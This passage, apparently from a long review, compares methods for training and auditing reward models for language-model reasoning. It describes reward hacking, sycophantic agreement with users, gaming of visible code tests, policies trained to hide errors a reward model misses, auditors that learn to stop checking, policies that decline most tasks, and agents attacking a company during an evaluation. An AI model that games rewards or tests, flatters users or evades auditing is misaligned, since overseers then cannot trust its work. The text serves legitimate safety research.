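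Training with the fixed reward model left both policies much worse than they had been before. The Qwen model's accuracy collapsed at around step 120 while its rewards rose nearly to the maximum, a clear case of reward hacking. Cooper began with the same reward model but updated it during training and avoided the collapse, so the updates mattered. The reward model's accuracy on a separate test stayed close to 89.7 per cent throughout.

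Yet Cooper beat the program alone by only 0.54 points on one model and 0.50 on the other, and another training run might reverse such small differences. A developer with an answer key could get almost all of the benefit from a program that takes little compute, without a reward model. Cooper is good evidence that frequent updates can make a learned reward model safe to train against, but it does little to show that using one in mathematics is worth the trouble.

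The starting reward model needed no human grading either. Eleven language models wrote 65,000 solutions, and the researchers kept the 58,700 on which Math-Verify and Qwen3-4B agreed. The outside evidence in Cooper consists of the correct answers and the rules that check other answers against them.

### EAPO and judgements that match the outcome

An answer key helps less when the reward model must judge something other than the answer. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning*, with questions about documents of up to 128,000 tokens. A policy can answer such a question correctly while citing an irrelevant passage, and rewarding only the answer encourages it to do so again.

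Their system, EAPO, makes the policy quote its evidence before it reasons. The reward model reads the passages quoted in all six attempts at a question, scores each set from 1 to 5, and the system rescales the scores within the group to lie between 0 and 1. The full reward is a weighted sum:

$$R = 0.1F + 0.3E + 0.6A$$

$F$ is 1 if the output has the required layout, $E$ is the rescaled evidence score, and $A$ is 1 if another language model finds that the answer matches the reference answer. A right answer gets 1.0 with the best evidence and 0.7 with the worst, while a wrong answer with the best evidence gets 0.4. RADO's product would give no reward to a lucky guess, meaning a right answer with the worst evidence. EAPO's sum still gives it most of the reward, but GRPO compares attempts within a group, so training still favors well-supported answers over lucky ones.

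Every 20 steps, EAPO retrains the reward model on the model's own recent judgements. It keeps only those that match the outcome, meaning high evidence scores for right answers and low scores for wrong ones.

This filter can make the retraining data more accurate than the reward model that produced it. Suppose, for illustration, that in 100 attempts the policy quotes good passages and answers correctly 54 times, quotes bad passages and answers wrongly 35 times, quotes bad passages but guesses correctly 6 times, and quotes good passages but answers wrongly 5 times. If the reward model judges passages correctly 80 per cent of the time, whether or not the answer is correct, the filter keeps on average about 71 correct judgements and 2 mistaken ones. About 97 per cent of the retraining data is therefore correct, compared with 80 per cent of the judgements before filtering.

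For the six lucky guesses, however, the filter leaves the reward model to retrain only on wrong judgements. It discards a correct low score for the bad passages, because that score conflicts with the right answer, and keeps a mistaken high one. EAPO was designed to discourage such guesses. Retraining on these errors does little harm while lucky guesses are rare, but it would do much more if the policy found a shortcut that made them common.

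The researchers compared EAPO with GRPO rewarded only for right answers, and averaged the results over eight benchmarks:

| Policy | Before training | GRPO, answers only | EAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 53.2 | 53.8 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 48.1 | 53.1 | 55.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 58.0 | 59.2 | 63.1 |

EAPO leads GRPO by 1.2 to 3.9 points, and both the evidence reward and the updates to the reward model contribute to that lead. To separate their effects, Guan and colleagues also trained the Thinking model with a fixed reward model. On a test of questions that require several facts, this version stopped improving after about 50 steps, while the full system kept improving. Over 60 steps of training the full system, the reward model went from picking the best of six sets of passages 69 per cent of the time to 74 per cent.

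The largest gain probably overstates the method's benefit a little, because the researchers chose the evidence weight of 0.3 after comparing several weights on the benchmarks. At a weight of 0.5, the Thinking model's average fell to 59.2, the same as GRPO without any evidence reward. The human evaluation is more reassuring. Annotators found that 97.3 per cent of the evidence EAPO quoted strictly supported the final answer, against 92.6 per cent for GRPO.

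EAPO uses two kinds of outside evidence. It filters judgements using the reference answers, and the documents contain the passages that the reward model has to assess.

### Mutual-Taught and before-and-after pairs

Shi and colleagues' system, Mutual-Taught, uses no reference answers. It trains on chat instructions, which usually have no single right response, and derives the reward model's labels from the fact that the policy has just been trained.

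The researchers split about 60,000 prompts into three parts. On the first part, the policy writes five responses to each prompt, the reward model ranks them, and DPO trains the policy on the resulting pairs. The system saves a copy of the policy every 50 steps and keeps the one whose responses the reward model most often ranks above the old policy's. If no copy wins at least 60 per cent of these comparisons, training stops.

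The old and new policies answer the same prompts from the second part, and the system marks the new policy's response as the better of each pair. The reward model trains on these pairs, mixed with some of the rankings from the first part. The updated reward model then guides another round of policy training on the third part.

Calling the newer response better assumes that training improved the policy. This assumption will often fail for individual prompts, so Mutual-Taught compares the old reward model's scores for the two responses. It drops a pair if the new response scores lower by at least one standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 1, for example, it drops a pair in which the old response scores 4 and the new one scores 2.5. If the new one scores 3.5, it keeps the pair and still counts the new response as better. Shi and colleagues keep these mildly doubtful pairs to stop the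 reward model from fitting the policy's outputs too closely.

The old reward model's scores are used to train the policy, choose which copy to keep and filter the pairs. If the model overrates a confident tone, the new policy will sound more confident than the old one, the labels will mark the confident responses as better, and the filter will keep those pairs. The updated reward model will then learn to score confidence even higher, and no step in the cycle adds information that could correct the error.

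The only outside evidence comes from the preference data that trained the original reward model before the cycle started. Shi and colleagues start each reward-model update from that original model, which prevents later errors from building up in the weights, though the errors can still return through the training pairs.

Mutual-Taught nevertheless has the best reported results of the three systems. Its policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 23.1 to 54.1 per cent. Three rounds of DPO with a fixed reward model, using all the prompts to train the policy, reached 47.2 per cent. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult technical requests, Mutual-Taught reached 38.4 per cent, compared with 34.7 per cent for the fixed reward model.

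Updating the reward model does not explain all of that 6.9-point lead on AlpacaEval. Mutual-Taught was already ahead by 38.4 to 33.6 after one round of policy training, when both methods had used the same original reward model. That early lead must have come from something else, such as choosing the best copy of the policy, or from chance.

A cleaner test used the reward models to train a different policy, Mistral-7B-Instruct, with everything else held constant. The policy scored 42.0 per cent on AlpacaEval when trained with the original reward model and 46.8 per cent with the final one. This is fairly strong evidence that the updates improved the reward model rather than merely adjusting it to the quirks of one policy.

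The improvement was also mostly confined to reasoning. On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models prefer the better of two responses, the average rose from 84.7 to 87.0. Accuracy on reasoning rose from 86.4 to 95.7, while ordinary chat fell 1.2 points, difficult chat rose 1.2 and safety stayed the same. Shi and colleagues suggest that the policy was stronger at reasoning to begin with and so produced better training pairs there, which would mean the method works best where the policy is already good.

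GPT-4 judged both chat benchmarks, so any bias it shares with the reward model would count as an improvement. For instance, responses on AlpacaEval grew about 15 per cent longer during training. The length adjustment should correct for a bias towards longer responses, but only because its designers already knew about it. Shi and colleagues warn that training could go too far if the cycle continued without limit.

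### DeepSeekMath-V2 and labels from repeated checking

A proof has no answer key, but a careful reader can tell whether it is valid without knowing how it was written. DeepSeekMath-V2 uses this property to replace expert labels partway through training.

Shao and colleagues first trained the reward model and the auditor on labels from mathematicians. They collected 17,503 competition problems that require proofs and had a general reasoning model write and repeatedly revise solutions. The mathematicians scored a sample of these proofs and graded the reward model's criticisms.

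The policy has to write a proof and then assess it. Its reward is

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times \left(0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z\right)$$

$R_Y$ is the reward model's score for the proof. $R_Z$ is the score for the self-assessment, calculated by multiplying its closeness to $R_Y$ by a grade for the quality of the criticism. A policy that writes a worthless proof earns 0.24 if it says so and nothing if it claims that the proof is correct. This gives the policy an incentive to look for faults and repair them before it finishes.

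Here, a policy counts as honest when its assessment agrees with the reward model's. Suppose a proof contains a fault that the reward model cannot detect, so it gives the proof a score of 1. A policy that declares the proof perfect earns the full reward of 1, while one that correctly reports a fatal fault earns only 0.76. In that case, training discourages the policy from admitting an error that the reward model has missed.

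As the policy improved, it wrote proofs that the reward model could no longer judge reliably in one attempt. The team needed labels for these proofs, and in the last two rounds of training obtained them without experts:

1. The reward model analyses each proof $n$ times.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a fault, the system runs $m$ audits of that report. The report counts as valid if most of the audits confirm it.
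3. The system looks at the analyses that gave the proof its lowest score. If at least $k$ of them are valid, the proof gets that score as its label.
4. If no analysis finds a valid fault, the label is 1. Any remaining proofs go to experts or out of the data.

This procedure could produce accurate labels even when the reward model and the audits are each unreliable. Suppose $n$ is 32, $m$ is 5 and $k$ is 2, each audit is right 80 per cent of the time, and all the attempts are independent. If a proof has a fatal flaw that the reward model finds in only 20 per cent of its attempts, the procedure correctly labels the proof as flawed 99 per cent of the time. If a proof is sound but the reward model wrongly reports a fatal flaw in 5 per cent of its attempts, at least two of the 32 analyses would report one about half the time. With audits, the procedure wrongly labels the sound proof as flawed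 only about 0.4 per cent of the time.

If the reward model never detects a flaw, all 32 analyses pass the proof, and the proof gets the label 1 however large $n$ is. Extra analyses therefore help only with flaws that the model sometimes detects.

The auditor does not help when the reward model misses an error, because its instructions tell it to treat an analysis that reports no faults as reasonable even if the proof contains obvious errors. The auditor therefore guards only against false rejection, and the only protection against false acceptance is the number of times the reward model checks the proof. This arrangement is sensible if the reward model's main failing is reporting faults that don't exist, but dangerous if it more often overlooks real ones.

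The fourth step also has a drawback, because in the rounds without experts the system has to discard proofs on which the evidence is mixed. Some of these would have been the most useful examples for retraining, which is why RADO sends hard cases to people.

Shao and colleagues don't report how closely the automatic labels agreed with expert judgement. The final results are easier to assess because mathematicians graded the competition proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also solved four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and received partial credit on a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with the best human score of 90.

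These scores required a lot of computation. For each problem, the system began with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, then combined and revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. Proofs that passed all 64 checks were usually right, at least on the problems that experts graded, which suggests that blind spots were uncommon in this kind of mathematics by the end of training. The competition results are weaker evidence about the automatic labels in particular, since the expert labels, the auditor and the heavy search all contributed to them. The team also reported better proofs than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 problems of its own, but that comparison is less persuasive because its own reward model graded the proofs.

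### Using no human labels and adding no new ones

Papers often describe these systems as working without human annotation. This can mean either that the training loop never used human judgements, or that it started with them and then stopped collecting more.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a loop of the purest kind, in which the reward for a response is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives it:

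$$r(y \mid x) = \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

Suppose a model gives the wrong answer to the coat problem, £96, a probability of 0.6 and the right answer, £100, a probability of 0.3. The reward for the wrong answer is then higher by log 2. If each round of training adds the current reward difference to the existing difference in log-probability, the wrong answer goes from twice as likely as the right one to four times as likely after one round and sixteen times after two. If the model had initially given £100 the higher probability, the same procedure would have made it more accurate. A loop like this can make a model more consistent, and it helps when the most likely answer is usually right, but it cannot detect when that answer is wrong.

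None of the other designs is this closed. Even the Self-Rewarding method has the model make an explicit judgement, which can differ from its first inclination, and Shi and colleagues point out that the method needs a strong starting model or earlier training on judgement data. Mutual-Taught and DeepSeekMath-V2 started with outside judgements and later stopped adding them. Cooper and EAPO use outside evidence in every round, in the form of an answer key.

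The difference between an answer key and a stock of old labels matters more than whether a person is present. If the key lists the coat's price as £100, a wrong solution can be rejected in the hundredth round as easily as in the first. An expert's label on an old proof applies only to that proof. It can affect the marking of a new one only through a model trained on it, and that model may have generalized incorrectly. Cooper can therefore correct its reward model on a mistake that first appears late in training, provided the mistake changes the final answer, while Mutual-Taught can do so only if its original reward model already gave the mistake a low score.

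DeepSeekMath-V2 falls between the two. Its old labels do not apply to new proofs, but the text of each new proof is new evidence that a model can examine repeatedly. Whether that is enough depends on how much of what makes a proof valid is in the text and whether the model can recognise it.

### Fields without answer keys

The most reliable results come from mathematics, where answers are unusually easy to check. Chen and colleagues conclude in their survey of self-improving systems that self-training works where answers can be checked, as in mathematics and programming, and degrades where they cannot. They rank training signals from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's assessment of itself at the bottom, and find that the strength of demonstrated improvement follows this order. Hong and colleagues accept the same limit for Cooper, which depends on checking tools and is therefore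 restricted to tasks with clear criteria for a right answer.

EAPO extends the approach somewhat beyond mathematics, since its questions concern ordinary documents, but each question still has a reference answer. If EAPO were used to train a model to assess a company's prospects from its annual report, the model could quote passages, but there would be no reference answer for its conclusion, so the filter could not test judgements against an outcome.

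Repeated checking can be tried in fields without answer keys, but it is less reliable when judging a text requires information that the text leaves out. A proof is supposed to contain everything the reader needs, so if many careful readings find no gap, that is some evidence that there is none. A legal opinion can be internally faultless but wrong because of a case it doesn't mention. If the model has no information about that case, it would pass the opinion in all thirty-two readings, and the procedure would label it sound. Giving the model a library to search would help, but the label would then depend on outside evidence.

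For open-ended tasks, a more cautious design keeps a supply of human preferences in the training data. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *URPO*, train one model as both policy and reward model, and mix three kinds of material in each batch. For problems in mathematics and programming, an answer key or a program supplies the reward. For open-ended instructions, the model scores its own responses. The third kind consists of responses that already have a known order of preference, and the model earns a reward for putting them in that order:

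$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} - \text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

If people prefer response A to B and B to C, and the model ranks them A, C, B, it gets two of the three pairs right and one wrong, so its reward is 1/3. Lu and colleagues call these human preferences an external anchor, meant to stop the model from hacking its own reward. The trained model scored 85.15 on RewardBench, and a separate reward model of the same design scored 83.55, so scoring its own work did not make the model a worse judge in general.

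The anchor needs no new annotation, but it consists of old preferences about other models' responses. If those responses include flattery, the anchor can help keep the reward model penalizing it. The anchor can't help with a fault that appears only in the newest version of the policy, and open-ended tasks have no answer key that would reveal that fault.

Developers who stopped training on human labels still had people check whether their systems worked. Mathematicians graded DeepSeekMath-V2's competition proofs, and annotators checked EAPO's quotations. Chen and colleagues classify most of the systems in their survey as trained on an automatic signal and audited by people. Such an audit is much cheaper than labelling every round, and it can reveal a bias that the training loop has strengthened, though usually only after the policy has learned it.

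## The case for a fixed reward model and an adversarially trained auditor

A developer can also look for a reward model's mistakes before training the policy on it. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces ARA, which trains an opponent to find answers that the reward model scores too highly, and an auditor to recognise those answers. The auditor then reduces suspect rewards while the policy trains. ARA never changes the reward model, whereas RADO and Cooper both retrain theirs.

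A fixed reward model cannot learn new errors from its own judgements, so it cannot be part of a self-reinforcing bias loop. The policy can still exploit the errors the reward model started with, as it did in Hong and colleagues' experiments, so ARA is meant to stop the policy from gaining reward that way.

### An opponent that seeks undeserved reward

The opponent starts as a copy of the model that will later become the policy, so it should find the same errors that the policy would find. Training pushes it to maximise

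$$R + \lambda \log A - \beta K$$

Here $R$ is the reward model's score for an answer, and $A$ is the auditor's estimated probability that the answer is genuine, meaning that it deserves its score. $K$ measures how far the opponent has drifted from its starting point, and penalizing this drift discourages gibberish that scores well. The constants $\lambda$ and $\beta$ set the weights of the last two terms.

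Suppose two answers both score 0.9, and $\lambda$ is 0.5, as in the experiments. If the auditor gives the first answer a 0.9 probability of being genuine and the second 0.2, the opponent earns about 0.85 for the first and 0.10 for the second, before the drift penalty. The opponent therefore learns to write answers that score highly and that the auditor cannot tell from genuine ones.

This objective doesn't require bad answers, since a good answer also scores highly and passes the auditor. The logarithm helps by heavily penalising answers that the auditor rates as suspicious. When Beigi and colleagues instead trained the opponent on the reward that the policy receives later, its yield of verified exploits fell from 0.71 to 0.44 because it shifted towards producing ordinary good answers.

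### What the auditor reads and learns from

The auditor takes as input the 4,096 internal activations that the reward model computes just before it reduces them to a single score. It does not receive the text of the answer. Two answers can get the same score for different reasons, and the activations may preserve that difference even though the score does not.

Suppose the policy correctly answers £100 to the coat problem, but the user insists the answer is £96. One reply explains politely why £100 is right. Another apologises and agrees with the user. A reward model trained on human preferences might give both replies 0.9, the first for its accuracy and the second for its pleasant tone. If accuracy and tone affect different parts of the activations, a small network can learn to tell the replies apart. ARA's auditor is such a network, with 25 to 50 million parameters.

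The auditor's positive examples are the responses that people preferred in the reward model's training data. Its negative examples are the opponent's responses to prompts of the same kind, so the auditor cannot separate the two groups by topic. The auditor's basic loss is $-\log A$ for a genuine answer and $-\log(1 - A)$ for an exploit, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. A second loss term pulls answers of the same kind together in the auditor's representation and pushes the two kinds apart.

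Since some of the opponent's answers are good, ARA has to choose which ones to use as negatives. It scores each answer as $(1 - C)G$. $G$ is high when a general test marks a high reward as suspicious, and $C$ is high when the activations point in the direction expected from human preferences for that prompt. The best negatives therefore have suspicious rewards and activations that match human preferences poorly. In the coding task described below, policies exploited the tests 27.9 per cent of the time when the auditor had trained on unfiltered negatives, compared with 18.4 per cent for the full method.

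The positive and negative examples come from different sources, so an auditor could do well in training by recognising the opponent's style. The policy starts out with that same style, so an auditor that had learned nothing else would reduce the policy's rewards whether its answers were good or bad. That probably didn't happen here, because the policies trained with ARA also became more helpful and solved more coding problems.

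### Keeping the opponent and the auditor in balance

If the auditor improves too fast, it rejects everything the opponent writes, and the opponent gets no useful signal about what to try next. If it improves too slowly, it misses new exploits. ARA uses three stabilisers to keep the two closely matched.

The first is a rule for when the auditor updates. For the first 200 steps, it updates once for every five opponent updates. After that, it updates only when its average confidence in the opponent's recent answers rises above 0.5, which means the opponent is mostly fooling it.

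The auditor trains on a mixture of new answers and a replay buffer of up to 1,000 past answers that scored highly and got past it at the time. Without the buffer, the auditor might forget how to detect an earlier exploit while learning the latest one, and the opponent could return to the earlier one. When the buffer fills up, ARA discards the answers that the auditor now detects easily. Cutting the buffer to 250 answers raised code gaming from 18.4 to 25.0 per cent.

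The opponent also trains against a slowly moving average of the auditor instead of its latest version. This prevents the opponent from adapting to quirks that the auditor will lose a few steps later. Each update mixes 99.5 per cent of the old average with 0.5 per cent of the new auditor, so the average takes about 138 updates to move halfway towards a changed auditor. With a faster average, which kept 99 per cent of its old value at each update, code gaming was 21.5 per cent.

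### Gating the reward

When this contest ends, Beigi and colleagues freeze the auditor and train the policy on a gated reward:

$$R_{\text{gated}} = R \times A^{\gamma}$$

The exponent $\gamma$ controls how severely suspicion reduces the reward. For the two replies about the coat, with invented auditor scores, it works as follows:

| Reply | $R$ | $A$ | Gated reward, $\gamma = 1$ | $\gamma = 2$ | $\gamma = 3$ |
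|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why £100 is right | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Agrees with the user on £96 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Without the gate, training does not favour the honest reply. With $\gamma$ at 2, the honest reply gets about 20 times as much reward. A larger exponent widens the gap, but it also reduces the reward for good answers the auditor is unsure about. An answer with $A$ at 0.5 keeps a quarter of its reward when $\gamma$ is 2 and only an eighth when it is 3. Beigi and colleagues got the best results with 2 for sycophancy and length, and 3 for code. Higher values made exploits rarer still but began to suppress good behaviour.

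The formula works as intended only for positive rewards. If a bad answer has a raw score of −2 and the gate multiplies it by 0.04, the result is −0.08, so the auditor's suspicion has raised the reward. Many reward models produce negative scores, which a developer would have to rescale first.

### Results on sycophancy and code

Beigi and colleagues tested ARA on three kinds of reward hacking. The sycophancy test measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees. The length test looks for needlessly long responses. In the coding test, the model can see the test cases, and code gaming means exploiting them instead of solving the problem. For Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, two of the results were:

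| Method | Sycophancy (%) | Code gaming (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.6 | 56.9 |
| Retrained reward model | 43.1 | 32.3 |
| ARA | 36.4 | 18.4 |

ARA did best on both measures, but retraining the reward model alone achieved nearly four fifths of its reduction in sycophancy and almost two thirds of its reduction in code gaming. The auditor therefore added a further reduction of 6.7 points in sycophancy and 13.9 in code gaming. Beigi and colleagues found a similar gap in all three model families they tested.

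They explain this gap by saying that a retrained reward model is a one-time fix that the policy can eventually get round, while the auditor acts throughout training. This is not very convincing, since the auditor is frozen by then and is just as much a one-time product. A better explanation may be that the auditor uses information in the activations that is lost in a single score. The comparison also does not show how ARA would fare against a reward model that retrains at every step, as Cooper's does.

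The paper reports that, before reinforcement learning, the model's rates were 36.2 per cent for sycophancy and 4.2 per cent for code gaming. If those figures use the same measures as the table, ARA prevented almost all of the sycophancy that training would have added, but still left code gaming at more than four times its starting rate.

To test the auditor, the researchers collected 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits, all with rewards above 0.85. The reward model scored the two groups almost identically, averaging 0.91 for the genuine answers and 0.89 for the exploits. GPT-4, which read only the text, gave them 0.78 and 0.34, and the auditor gave them 0.89 and 0.21. This is strong evidence that the activations contain a signal that the score lacks. It is weaker evidence about how well the auditor separates good and bad answers from a single policy, because the genuine answers came from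 the human preference data.

The paper's error rates also need to be read with care. In its analysis of the gate, the sycophancy auditor misclassified 6.8 per cent of one group of answers and 8.6 per cent of the other. In another test, its AUC for sycophancy was 0.82, meaning that it ranked a random genuine answer above a random exploit 82 per cent of the time. The two error rates imply an AUC of at least 0.85, so the figures must come from different sets of answers, and the AUC of 0.82 is the safer guide.

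These tasks test reward hacking in general, not reasoning in particular. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* does the same, using coding and sycophancy to compare penalties for detected hacking with other remedies. An auditor that detects flattery may fail to detect mathematical mistakes, such as treating 20 per cent as £20. Auditors trained on sycophancy also detected excessive length well, and vice versa, but transfer to and from code gaming was much weaker, with AUCs between 0.55 and 0.62, where guessing would give 0.5. A developer using ARA for mathematical reasoning would probably have to train a new auditor on mathematical mistakes.

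### What ARA depends on

ARA needs access to the activations of a fixed reward model. If the reward model were retrained, the same 4,096 activation values could come to mean something else, and what the auditor had learned about them would be out of date. A developer therefore cannot simply add ARA to a co-evolving system like RADO. To repair the reward model, a developer could instead use the method in Pathmanathan and Huang's *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, which uses the reward model itself to search for responses that it misjudges.

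Beigi and colleagues also freeze the auditor. They argue that an auditor that kept learning would give the policy a changing target, and that one trained against a strong opponent should withstand the milder pressure of ordinary training. However, the policy can still behave in ways the opponent never tried, and the frozen auditor cannot learn from them.

Human preferences also limit what the auditor can detect. If the people who labelled the original data liked confident but mistaken explanations, the auditor's positive examples would include such explanations. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that failures caused by the preference data may need other remedies.

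### What the policy and the auditor earn

ARA's auditor examines every answer, because running a small network takes little compute. When an audit takes more resources, such as a debate between models or a person's time, it matters whether training keeps rewarding the auditor for auditing.

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, study this question with a model from the economics of crime. Gary Becker argued in 1968 that a rational offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance of detection and the penalty. In the paper's model, the policy (called the solver) can give a sound answer or a persuasive wrong one, and the auditor decides whether to send the answer for a full check. One of the paper's authors explains in a post, *alignment as equilibrium design*, that an incentive here means a training signal that makes some behaviour more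 likely, so the comparison does not assume that models deliberate like offenders.

The policy earns $r_{\text{pass}}$ if nobody audits its answer or the check clears it, and a smaller amount, $r_{\text{caught}}$, if the check finds it wrong. The model also assumes that a wrong answer brings some extra gain $g$, because earlier training may have favoured plausible guesses over admissions of ignorance. If the auditor audits a share $q$ of the answers, training favours sound answers when

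$$q\,(r_{\text{pass}} - r_{\text{caught}}) > g$$

The auditor earns $r_{\text{catch}}$ for catching a wrong answer, loses $r_{\text{false}}$ for auditing a sound one, and pays $r_{\text{audit}}$ for every audit. If a share $p$ of the policy's answers are sound, training favours auditing when

$$(1 - p)\,r_{\text{catch}} - p\,r_{\text{false}} > r_{\text{audit}}$$

The second condition becomes harder to meet as $p$ rises, because a better policy produces fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs that the auditor could wrongly flag.

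Suppose the policy earns 1 for passing and −1 if caught, and a wrong answer brings an extra gain of 0.5. Training then favours sound answers as long as the auditor checks more than 25 per cent of all answers. Suppose also that the auditor earns 1 for a catch, loses 1 for a false alarm and loses 0.2 for each audit. Auditing then increases the auditor's reward only while fewer than 40 per cent of answers are sound. Once more than 40 per cent are sound, training pushes the auditor to check less, and when it checks less than 25 per cent of answers, training pushes the policy back towards wrong ones.

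The two pressures balance when 40 per cent of the answers are sound and the auditor checks 25 per cent of them. A heavier penalty for the policy does not raise the share of sound answers. If the policy loses 3 when caught instead of 1, the auditor checks only 12.5 per cent of answers at the new balance point, and 40 per cent are still sound. Economists call this the paradox of penalties. For 90 per cent of answers to be sound at the balance point, the designer would have to change the auditor's payoffs, for example by raising the reward for a catch from 1 to 11.

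These numbers are a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size. Agarwal and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which heavier punishment reduced inspection, as the theory predicts, but potential offenders responded to penalties more than it predicts. The balance is also unstable, so training may circle around it or move away from it. The researchers conclude that the rewards themselves should change during training.

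### When the auditor stops auditing

They tested this idea on programming problems, using two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. The policy wrote a program or declined to answer. The auditor then wrote one test intended to expose a bug, or declined. They used existing tests to check whether each program was correct, so the rewards depended on outside evidence. In each of 80 rounds, they trained the policy and then the auditor with GRPO. Between rounds, a controller chose one of eight sets of rewards.

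Under one fixed set of rewards that looked reasonable, the auditor almost stopped testing programs. A little over halfway through training, it declined 99.7 per cent of the time. The rewards help explain why. The auditor received no penalty for declining to test a wrong program and earned 0.05 for declining to test a correct one. It could lose 1 for a test that wrongly failed a correct program, and it lost 2 for an invalid test. As the policy wrote more correct programs, declining became the safest choice.

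The main results give the share of all attempts on held-out problems that were wrong programs, so declining to answer does not count as an error:

| Training | Wrong programs (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 61.9 |
| Policy alone | 62.2 |
| With auditor, simple right-or-wrong rewards | 60.8 |
| With auditor, default rewards kept fixed | 59.8 |
| With auditor, changing rewards | 28.6 |

The changing rewards produced 52 per cent fewer wrong programs than the best alternative. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming-contest problems, they cut the rate of wrong programs from 84.00 per cent with simple rewards to 56.75 per cent, a relative reduction of 32 per cent.

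But a policy can reduce its errors by refusing to answer. When Agarwal and colleagues trained the policy alone and gave it a reward of 0.1 for declining, it declined 97.5 per cent of the time, and only 1 per cent of its attempts were wrong programs. The policy trained with changing rewards was more selective. When the researchers forced it to answer the LiveCodeBench problems it had declined, it failed 99 per cent of them. When they forced it to answer every problem, it failed 85 per cent, almost exactly the untrained model's error rate. On LiveCodeBench, the policy seems to have learned when to decline rather than how to write better programs. It also solved fewer of the benchmark's problems than the policy trained with simple rewards.

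The experiment provides little evidence about whether the controller chose well. Over 80 rounds it used the eight sets of rewards about equally often, between 8 and 11 times each, and its final estimates of their value were nearly equal. The comparisons used a single set of rewards throughout, so switching at random might have worked as well. Each main result also comes from one training run. The collapse of auditing under fixed rewards is the more useful finding for anyone training an auditor, because it matches the theory and the rewards make the cause fairly clear.

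### Random review and the need for a judge

Agarwal and colleagues also propose a way to penalize the auditor for failing to flag mistakes. The auditor screens every answer using little compute and sends the ones it flags to a more reliable judge, which could be a person. The system also sends the judge a random share of the unflagged answers, without telling the policy or the auditor which ones. If the judge finds a mistake that the auditor missed, the policy and the auditor can both lose reward.

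Even a low rate of random review can expose a recurring mistake. If the judge reviews 5 per cent of unflagged answers, a mistake that occurs once will probably escape, but if the policy makes it 60 times, the judge has about a 95 per cent chance of reviewing at least one case. Random review also helps estimate how many mistakes the auditor misses. If the judge finds 5 in this sample, the unflagged answers probably contain about 100, because the sample is a twentieth of the total. Both calculations assume that the judge recognises the mistakes in the answers it reviews. Agarwal and colleagues haven't tested the proposal, and they note that random review deters wrong answers only if the penalty is large enough and the judge reliable enough.

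A commenter on *alignment as equilibrium design* objects that the approach assumes a known and trustworthy way to check answers. In the coding experiment, program tests provided that check. Where nobody can check an answer reliably, carefully designed rewards will only train the policy and the auditor to agree with an unreliable judge.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) makes a related objection to adversarial training. A policy can generate unlimited scored examples, but information about what people want comes from a limited supply of human judgements. Training a checker and a policy against each other does not add to that supply, so ambiguous cases still need human labels. The objection applies to ARA, whose opponent can produce endless negative examples while the positive ones come from a fixed set of human preferences. The essay predicts that adversarial training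 will work in the short term but fail as optimisation becomes more powerful.

The same essay argues that developers are still far from that limit. It discusses an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation. Any competent model asked to judge the attack would have condemned it, so no new human label was needed. But the reward didn't reflect that judgement. An auditor can help with failures of this kind even if it knows nothing its developers don't.

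## The case that self-training amplifies its own errors

ARA avoids the self-reinforcing bias loop because its reward model never learns from its own judgements. Systems that keep retraining lack that protection, and most of the evidence about what can happen to them comes from policies that reward themselves. In the simplest of these systems, the policy answers each question several times, and every answer that agrees with the majority earns a reward. The method needs no answer key, reward model or auditor. It relies on right answers agreeing and wrong answers varying, which is often the case, but it fails when the policy tends to repeat the same mistake.

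### How a shared mistake gains votes

Suppose the policy tries the coat problem eight times. Five attempts add 20 per cent and get £96, two get the right answer of £100, and one takes off 20 per cent and gets £64. Majority voting gives each £96 answer a reward of 1 and the other three answers 0. With an answer key, only the two £100 answers would have earned a reward, so seven of the eight rewards are wrong, all except the 0 for £64.

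GRPO then compares each reward with the rest of the group. The rewards have a mean of 0.625 and a standard deviation of 0.484, so each £96 answer gets an advantage of about +0.77 and each £100 answer gets −1.29. If the rewards had come from an answer key, the £100 answers would have had +1.73 and the £96 answers −0.58. The update makes the policy more likely to add 20 per cent and less likely to divide by 0.8, so the next group of eight will probably contain more £96 answers.

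He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out where this leads. If training on one round of votes ran to completion, every solution with the majority answer would gain probability by the same factor relative to the rest. For a majority answer with probability $p$, the new probability is

$$p' = \frac{kp}{kp + 1 - p}$$

Here $k$ is $e^{1/\beta}$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the policy near its previous version. A single training step covers only part of this distance. If $k$ is 2 and each round does run to completion, the coat problem develops as follows:

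| Rounds of training | Probability of £96 (%) | Probability of £100 (%) | Groups of eight without a single £100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.5 | 25.0 | 10 |
| 1 | 76.9 | 15.4 | 26 |
| 2 | 87.0 | 8.7 | 48 |
| 3 | 93.0 | 4.7 | 68 |

The answer £96 gains votes between the first row and the last without any new evidence for it. The extra votes come entirely from training on earlier votes, but anyone who treats agreement as a sign of correctness would trust the answer more after each round.

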